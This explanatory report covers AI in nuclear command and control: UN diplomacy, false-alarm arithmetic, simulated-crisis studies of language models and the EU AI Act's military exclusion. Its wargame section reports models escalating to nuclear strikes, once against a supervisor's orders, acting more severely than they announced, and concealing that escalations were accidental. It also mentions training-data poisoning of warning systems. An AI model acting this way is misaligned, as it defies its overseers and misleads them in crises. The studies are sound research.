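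The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies under which no such system may "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they apply them. It also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

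Besides the risk of a machine launching weapons by itself, its preamble lists distorted information, shorter time to react, intrusion, and invented or misleading outputs. No other text in the table spells out how AI could mislead a person who remains formally in charge.

The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had also voted no in committee (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

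The states that voted against the resolution gave different reasons. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated the three governments' 2022 promise. They have a point about the text, since the only benefits it describes concern disarmament, such as verifying that a state has dismantled its weapons, and it does not mention more reliable warning. But this seems a weak reason to vote no when the resolution's demand is so close to what the three already promise, and they could have registered the complaint by abstaining.

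Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. They report that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and that China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan objected instead that the resolution overlooked AI risks outside command and control, and differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose. The US vote also fitted a wider change of policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the country voted against a general resolution on military AI in the same session after supporting a similar one in 2024.

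The divide has lasted. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons at a conference in December 2026. The nuclear powers did not attend.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

When Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

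Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The report relies on Bessent's account and gives neither a joint text nor a Chinese version.

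If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding is much broader than the Biden-Xi sentence because it includes conventional operations. It may also demand less, since "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and an officer who switched on a system days before it fired would arguably have been involved. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike is plainly a major military operation. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

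It makes sense to wait for a text because the two sides' accounts of a meeting can differ. After the two leaders met in Beijing in May, Trump said that they had discussed "denuclearization" and had reached "a very good understanding". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. Each side could also have recalled the Shenzhen talks selectively. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

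### Whether a person at the last step is enough

Requiring a person to give the final order to use nuclear weapons prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war on its own. States can agree to this rule without revealing anything about their sensors, and it is the only one that every nuclear power seems willing to accept. The rule is worth having, but it does not protect against a machine giving someone misleading information, which seems at least as likely as a machine acting alone.

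How much a leader should believe a warning depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million. The satellites would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and they raise a false alarm on one night in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

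A single alarm from a fairly good system is therefore almost certainly false, which is why the United States looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Suppose the radars also detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and that their errors are independent of the satellites' errors. If both systems give an alarm, the probability that the attack is real rises to 91 per cent.

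Now suppose that the military installs a program that combines the satellite and radar data. The program uses the satellite alarm to interpret faint radar echoes, so it "confirms" half of all false satellite alarms. When both sensors seem to agree, the probability of a real attack is now only about 2 per cent. But the president's screen still shows agreement between satellites and radar, and the officers giving the briefing may still believe the old figure. A president who then ordered a launch would be in the loop and have full legal authority, but would be acting on false evidence.

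The error rates of real warning systems are secret, and officers look at more than two sensors. They also consider the political situation, which can make them more likely to misjudge an alarm. If the chance of an attack in a severe crisis were one in 1,000, a single satellite alarm would have a 91 per cent probability of being real, so officers who overestimated the danger would find a false alarm convincing.

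Leaders would also have little opportunity to notice the problem. Mennesson and Harjani warn that people under pressure may rely too much on a model's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's. The 2003 Tornado shootdown supports this warning, since the Patriot crew could have held fire but trusted the software's wrong label. Keating makes a similar case, citing a September 2026 CNN report about an American incident involving false intelligence during the war with Iran.

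### The case for better warning

Supporters of AI have a strong argument that it could prevent false alarms. The 1983 alarm came from crude software that mistook sunlit clouds for rockets, and a modern image-recognition model could probably learn the difference. People also make dangerous mistakes with simple equipment. In 1979, a training exercise that had got into the live American warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack until officers checked other sensors. Software that caught such errors would make everyone safer, including the country falsely suspected of attacking. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

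In the example, suppose that AI cuts false satellite alarms tenfold. If the radars remain independent, both sensors would give a false alarm on the same night once in about 270,000 years, instead of once in about 27,000. But if the same upgrade also makes the program confirm half of the remaining false alarms, this would happen once in about 550 years, or about 50 times as often as before the upgrade.

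AI seems most useful when it improves each sensor separately, and most dangerous when it merges their data before anyone has seen each sensor's results. A cautious military would have its satellite and radar teams reach their own conclusions first, and would show the leader any disagreement between them instead of a single combined score. Stanislav Petrov had a similar safeguard in 1983, because the operators looking at the images worked separately from the computer.

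Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If a president has six minutes and software cuts processing by three, the president would have nine. That benefit disappears if commanders use the saved minutes to demand an earlier decision, or if the enemy fears a faster response and shortens its own procedures.

The optimistic case is weakest on testing. There is no record of a real nuclear missile attack to train a model on, so engineers have to use test launches, space launches and simulations. These show what a rocket's exhaust looks like, but reveal little about how a real attack would unfold or how an enemy would try to disguise it. Mennesson and Harjani add that an adversary could poison the training data so that a system ignores a particular threat. The system would then miss an attack rather than raise a false alarm, and the fault might stay hidden until a crisis.

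Reducing false alarms also creates a risk, because an officer who has never seen the system make a mistake has less reason to doubt it. Commanders could test both the staff and the software by planting false warnings in exercises and recording how often the staff caught them.

### Checking a promise about software

States cannot easily check whether others are keeping a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that requires a person's approval during an inspection could be updated the next day to run without it. No state will let a rival examine its launch procedures closely, because the rival might learn how to block or imitate an order. Checks on the number of weapons have also weakened, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

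Verifying a promise of human control matters less if leaders want to keep it anyway, and most do. Few presidents would want a machine to take the most important decision of their lives. But a government that expects its leaders to die in the first minutes of a war has a reason to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Perimeter system shows. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter so secret that the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Such secrecy defeats the system's purpose, because it cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it.

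Without opening their command centres, states could still publish, at least in general terms, which of the six functions use AI. They could also say whether satellite and radar warnings stay separate until a person has reviewed them, and what officers must do when sensors disagree. A rival could not confirm every detail, but published procedures give a country's own legislators and auditors something to check, and an official who wanted to change them would have to explain why.

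A direct line between governments would help in the case that worries people most, when a leader receives a doubtful missile warning and needs to ask the other side what it has launched. The answer might be a lie, but together with an independent radar reading it could justify waiting. If the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September covers false missile warnings, it may help more in those minutes than another statement about human control.

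## Language models in simulated international crises

Staff officers can already use the language models in the Maven Smart System to draft courses of action, and most nuclear powers have left open whether a model may advise their leaders in a crisis. Researchers cannot observe how a model would advise leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so they test models in simulated ones. The models often escalate, but how far depends heavily on the design of the simulation.

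### A typical experiment

A researcher writes a scenario, such as a territorial dispute between two nuclear powers, and tells a model which state it leads or advises. The prompt describes each side's forces and lists the available actions, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack. The model writes down its reasoning and picks an action. Software then works out the consequences, adds them to the history and prompts for the next move. The researcher has ranked the actions by severity, so the record shows how far and how fast each model escalated.

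Some experiments stop after a single move. Researchers can easily repeat these thousands of times, but cannot use them to study how two sides provoke each other.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight imaginary countries. In each simulation, one language model controlled all eight countries. The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began without any conflict.

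All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began peacefully. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against one another, and the jumps in violence were sudden and hard to predict. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results, though they expect real military users would also give a model goals and a history.

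The 2026 position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 experiment that found similar results in 12 later models. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's moves. The models are poor substitutes for a group of experts because the players they simulated hardly interacted in these discussions,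 and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

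On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither leader saw the other's choice until both had committed. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number, which the models did not see. Returning to the pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a nuclear threat against major cities was 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres was 1,000.

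Every game included nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne reports that 95 per cent of games reached tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic strikes. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in its 14 appearances. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Games in which it reached 1,000 | Games in which it chose 1,000 |
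| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 2 | 0 |

The 95 per cent figure is probably too high. Payne counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use, but that range includes the threats at 850 and 950, in which no weapon is fired. He mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat without earlier nuclear use. If those cases came from three separate games and no strike followed, a nuclear weapon was used in only 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

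The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. When one side launched a nuclear strike, the other backed down only about one time in six. James Johnson, who has written a book on AI and nuclear strategy, suggested in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that AI might strengthen deterrence by making threats more credible. Payne's games offer little support for that, at least when the opponent is another model.

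### Signals and deadlines

The announcements mattered because each model could see how often its opponent had done what it announced. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. In one game it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward and then threatened the enemy's cities. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, so its opponents could not use them to predict its actions reliably.

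Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. In games without a deadline, it took an action rated 450 or higher in one of six appearances and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it did so in all eight appearances and won six. The median rating of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

In one of these games, which had a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5.2 led a government facing overthrow. It held back for most of the first 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes on military targets and described the strikes as "controlled". Payne suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule out escalation, though he cannot test this without access to OpenAI's training data.

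The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and in two of the four the models were told that their survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges this problem but reports that GPT-5.2 also held back in earlier runs of one of those scenarios without an enforced deadline. Those runs support his view, though they were not among the 21 games. The obvious next step would be to play every scenario with and without a deadline.

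### Whether the game invited escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded aggression. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding therefore always lost territory, and deaths did not affect the score. This makes it less surprising that no model conceded anything.

One rule in particular favoured using nuclear weapons. A threat against cities counted as 350 until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 afterwards. An all-out conventional war counted as 100, so the gap between the threat and an opponent fighting such a war grew from 250 to 750 after the first nuclear strike. The models were not shown these numbers, but they were shown who was gaining territory.

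The wording of some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini's all-out attack, the only one that a model deliberately chose, came on the fourth turn of that scenario.

Payne replies that a familiar Cold War setting lets the models draw on relevant knowledge, and that each model played both sides. His best argument is that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. In the first-strike scenario, for example, Claude opened at 0 against Gemini because it judged the intelligence about an imminent attack too uncertain to act on, and eventually won. This shows that the prompts did not dictate each model's behaviour, but since all three models played under the same rules, it doesn't show that the overall level of violence would have been as high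 under neutral ones.

Payne also added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Once a side reached nuclear signalling, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Payne acknowledges this but still cites those games as evidence that GPT-5.2 was "willing" to go to the top of the scale. The post adds that no model chose an action of 450 or above in more than 11 per cent of its moves, which readers could not easily infer from a headline about 95 per cent of games.

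Claude may also have been lucky. It reached exactly 850 ten times, and from there an accident of two or three steps would have meant all-out war. If accidents happened 10 per cent of the time and each size was equally likely, each of those ten moves had about a 7 per cent chance of causing all-out war, and the chance that at least one would do so was about 50 per cent. A model's choices are therefore better evidence of its tendencies than the outcomes of its games.

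Accidents occurred in 46 turns. Although the prompts suggested mentioning them, no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. This is worrying because, in a real crisis, that would be the most useful thing to say.

### Asking in Japanese

Later tests replaced the full game with a single question that researchers could repeat many times. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for only the last move of a ten-round game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory without any risk of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was already winning comfortably, so a launch was unnecessary.

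Even then, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 English runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In Japanese, Gemini Pro's rate fell to 13 per cent and Sonnet's to zero. The language in which Touchent told the model to reason affected its launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

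Models sometimes launched more often in languages other than English. Gemini Pro launched in every run of this scenario in French and Portuguese. When neither side was ahead, Opus never launched in English but did so in 30 per cent of runs in Portuguese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. This is plausible, but he could not inspect the training data to check.

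### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team comes from the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on language models for the US military. The team's experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real states in the leading role. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

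Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The team worries that software that suggests threats this often could make them seem more normal.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and the most likely to choose no escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. In separate arms control scenarios, it refused to cooperate 69 per cent of the time.

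The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. On average across the models, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the difference may reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

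The team also checked whether its short list of options had distorted the results. When it added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option already on the list. The fixed list therefore seems to have distorted the escalation results only moderately.

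All three of the 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2. The model launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen's escalation scenarios, and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Touchent made a launch safe and certain to win, while Jensen's team offered no reward for winning. A launch rate therefore means very little without a description of the set-up.

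### Games, people and real crises

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is playing a game. Touchent presented his test as an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Rivera's team instead did not mention a simulation and told the models that their actions would have real consequences, although a model could probably infer that countries named after colours were invented. The models escalated there too, so recognising the game cannot easily explain all of the escalation. But nobody has tested a model that had good reason to treat a nuclear crisis as real.

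There is little evidence comparing the models with people. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team used human players, and Jensen's team explains that experts disagree so much that it would have needed answers from a wide range of them. The wargame format may make people more aggressive too. Rivera and colleagues cite research by Emery, who found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. Without human players under the same rules, it is impossible to tell how much of the violence in Payne's games came from the models.

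Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these experiments as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that models playing each other provide data only about models. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

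Payne hopes that simulations could also teach us about human crises, if researchers first establish where models reason like people. That seems far off, since models and experts agreed on only half the actions in Lamparth's wargame. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests how communication and the length of a game affect models' behaviour, but does not claim that the models mirror human leaders.

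Finding out what a model would advise, however, requires data about models, and a bias in the training texts could affect that advice too. No state is known to let a language model make such decisions. Payne (2026) agrees in *Shall we play a game?* that "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" and says he is concerned with models that support human strategists. According to TechSpot, he has also stressed that his study does not prove that current systems are dangerous. But a model that only advises can still influence a decision, and Rivera and colleagues warn that automation bias could leave it effectively in charge.

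### Testing a model before a ministry adopts it

A defence ministry that wanted a model to suggest responses in a crisis could base an acceptance test on these experiments. It would need to ask each question many times, even though an officer in a crisis may well ask only once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a tester who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

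Testers need many runs to find rare answers. If a model recommends nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 157 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. If 1,000 runs produce no such recommendation, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, and only for questions like those in the test. A ministry can therefore use an acceptance test to justify rejecting a model, but not to show that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further, stating that there is no way to verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation.

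The questions should vary in the ways that have already changed models' answers. A ministry could ask them with and without a deadline, for its own state and for its rivals, and in every language its staff use. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) makes the same point about deadlines, warning that a single scenario may not be enough to judge a model. Jensen and colleagues also recommend shuffling the order of the options and examining the complete system, because documents, tools and standing instructions can change how a model behaves. The team's results apply only to the model versions it tested. AI companies have since released newer models, and a ministry would have to repeat its tests after each update.

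None of these experiments measured how the model's advice affects a person's decisions. A ministry could test this by giving two groups of officers the same simulated crisis, letting only one group consult the model, and comparing their decisions. It should include some cases in which the model recommends something rash and record how many officers reject the recommendation.

Jensen's team does not say how much inconsistency is acceptable, which surely depends on what the model is used for. Panda and Reddie recommend using models in wargames to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and sort through notes afterwards, while people make the decisions. Varied answers could even help when a model suggests an adversary's responses, since the players would have more of them to prepare for.

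## The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and several "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, which are legal under strict conditions. Most other AI systems face few or no duties.

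The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore deploy a targeting program without meeting requirements that companies will soon have to meet when they use AI to sort CVs. But the exclusion makes very little difference for much of the software in an ammunition depot, because the Act would require almost nothing of a civilian version.

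### What Article 2(3) excludes

The military exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which sets out the Act's scope. The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

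The Act treats selling a system and using it separately. If a company sells a stock-forecasting program to shops, the sale falls under the Act, but if an army then uses the program to count shells, the army's use does not. Recital 24, which explains the clause, confirms this and adds that the Act applies when someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

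The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use systems, which companies make or sell for both civilian and military purposes. The Act still applies to these systems, and the provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) must make sure it complies.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain that the military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. A private contractor that uses AI to track drones for an army is therefore outside the Act, just as the army is. The same test should bring some defence ministry systems under the Act. A ministry that used AI to shortlist civilian accountants would probably struggle to call this a military purpose, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

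A separate clause excludes systems that are not offered in the EU if their output is used there only for military purposes. The Act normally applies to a company outside the EU if someone uses its system's output inside the EU. For example, an American firm might analyse satellite images on servers in Virginia for farmers in Iowa and for the Polish army, without ever offering the system in Europe. The main clause might not fully exclude this system, because it is not exclusively military. The separate clause does, because only the Polish army uses the output in the EU, and it does so for a military purpose. If the firm began sending crop forecasts to a Polish farmer, it could no longer rely on that clause.

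Nobody has to apply for the exclusion. A company that considers its product purely military does not have to register it or notify anyone, so a regulator would probably learn of a doubtful case only through a leak, a complaint or a competitor.

### How the wording changed, and the reasons for it

The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. In late 2022 the member states, negotiating in the Council, proposed a broader exclusion that added defence and national security, covered private contractors and output from AI systems outside the EU, and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament kept the Commission's narrower wording.

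The final text combines the Council's longer list of purposes with the Commission's word "exclusively". Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the negotiators settled the wording in the last stage of the talks, and that the member states had tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed law on electronic privacy. Recital 24 still shows traces of the compromise. Its opening sentence excludes military systems without the word "exclusively", although later sentences bring dual-use systems back into the Act's scope.

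The recital gives two reasons for the exclusion. The first is that the EU treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The second is that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

The treaty argument for the exclusion is strong for intelligence services but weaker for military products. The EU already has laws on how governments buy defence equipment and how companies move it between member states, so the treaties evidently do not rule out all regulation of the defence market. Governments wanted the exclusion and could cite the treaties as a good reason for it.

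International law is a sensible choice for judging an attack, since product-safety inspectors could add little on whether a strike was lawful. It is less helpful for managing weapons depots, because no international body inspects military software before an army buys it, and no treaty sets a standard for the logs that software should keep.

### Duties that mostly start in 2027

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life (Article 9) and build in automatic logging (Article 12). They will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) and so that it reaches a suitable level of accuracy, which they must state in the instructions (Article 15). Article 14 names automation bias as something the people overseeing the system must be able to stay alert to, and they must also be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system.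 Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) also lists data governance, transparency and registration in an EU database among the requirements.

These duties do not yet bind civilian companies. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard.

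The dates below come from that briefing, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
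| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates child abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

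Civilian users of high-risk AI systems currently have few obligations under the Act, so the exclusion will make little difference to armies for the next year. The difference will grow in December 2027, when more obligations for civilian users take effect.

### Four systems under the Act

The exclusion applies differently to different parts of an arsenal. In the table, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

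| System | Does the Act apply? | Who has duties? | What does the exclusion remove? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An army's ammunition forecaster | No | Nobody | Very little, since a civilian version would not be high-risk |
| A targeting system | No | Nobody | The bans, and the high-risk duties if it identifies people by their faces or bodies |
| A logistics product for armies and retailers | Yes, except to the army's use | The provider, and retailers as deployers | The army's duties as a deployer |
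| A military tracking tool that border police later use | Yes, to the police use | The border police | Checks during the tool's development, but no duties for the police use |

### Whether a stock forecaster is high-risk at all

Software can be high-risk under the Act if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including policing, employment, border control and critical infrastructure, but not warehouses or retail stock.

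Critical infrastructure is the closest category, but a system there is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the draft leaves out tools that merely inform, organise or optimise. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* gives the draft's example of software that forecasts electricity demand, which is not high-risk if other systems handle safety. Software that forecasts demand for tinned tomatoes is surely not high-risk either. Under the 2026 amendments, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a system that only improves performance or efficiency likewise has no safety function.

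A shop that uses a forecasting system would therefore have only light duties, such as helping staff learn about AI. The military exclusion exempts an army that runs a system like the Quarterly Resupply Model, the US Army's ammunition forecasting system, from little beyond these duties.

Small changes in a product can change whether it counts as high-risk. Software that detects worn parts in a power station may be a safety component if skipping the repair could directly injure someone. A warehouse program that also monitors workers or assigns tasks based on their behaviour would probably fall under the employment heading. Under the Commission's draft, connected parts count as a single system when they jointly influence a decision about a person, so a company cannot avoid the duties by splitting such a program into modules.

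The Act's high-risk categories do not always match the danger a system poses. An error in a quarry company's program for laying out an explosives store could kill people, as could an error in the US Air Force's storage planner. Yet the quarry program seems to fall outside the high-risk list, unless it forms part of a regulated product, because the infrastructure category covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

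The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force.

### What the exclusion takes from targeting

The exclusion in Article 2(3) clearly covers a system like Maven when armed forces use it to choose targets. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Belgium. The exclusion is only part of the reason that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and logging, do not apply to targeting software. Without the exclusion, a program that labels trucks in drone video still would not be high-risk, because nothing in Annex III covers the use of force. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas, so Parliament and the member states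 would have to write new rules to regulate targeting.

Without the exclusion, the Act would cover military software that recognises individuals from a distance, since remote biometric identification is already on its high-risk list. Article 14 generally requires two trained people to check a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border forces. Because of the exclusion, the Act does not require any such check before an army fires a missile at a person the software has identified.

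The Act's duties would still be a useful model for military rules. Automatic logs, for instance, might have helped investigators establish whether software put the school at Minab on the American target list or kept it there. A log would not have stopped the strike, and a ministry could keep it secret from outsiders, but the ministry's own investigators could read it.

### One product for armies and shops

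If a company sells the same logistics program to supermarkets and to three armies, the Act covers the program because it has a civilian market, and the company must meet whatever duties apply. The supermarkets have duties as deployers, but the armies have none, and Recital 24 protects their freedom to use the program for military purposes.

These rules have little effect if the program is an ordinary forecaster. They matter more if one feature is high-risk, such as a module that monitors warehouse workers, because the company must then build logs and controls into the product it sells to supermarkets. Armies that buy the same version also get the logs and controls, but the Act does not require them to use these features.

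The company could instead produce a separate military version and keep it outside the Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks suppliers to both markets will in effect have to develop two systems, but also doubts a separate version will always be profitable. That doubt seems more persuasive for logistics, because maintaining two versions of a program costs money every year, while leaving a log switched on costs almost nothing. For a product that handles classified data, the armies would probably want their own version anyway.

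Under the Commission's draft, a company that advertises a system as suitable for almost anything has to accept that its purposes include high-risk ones. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not keep the system out of the high-risk category if the sales material encourages them.

### From the front line to the border

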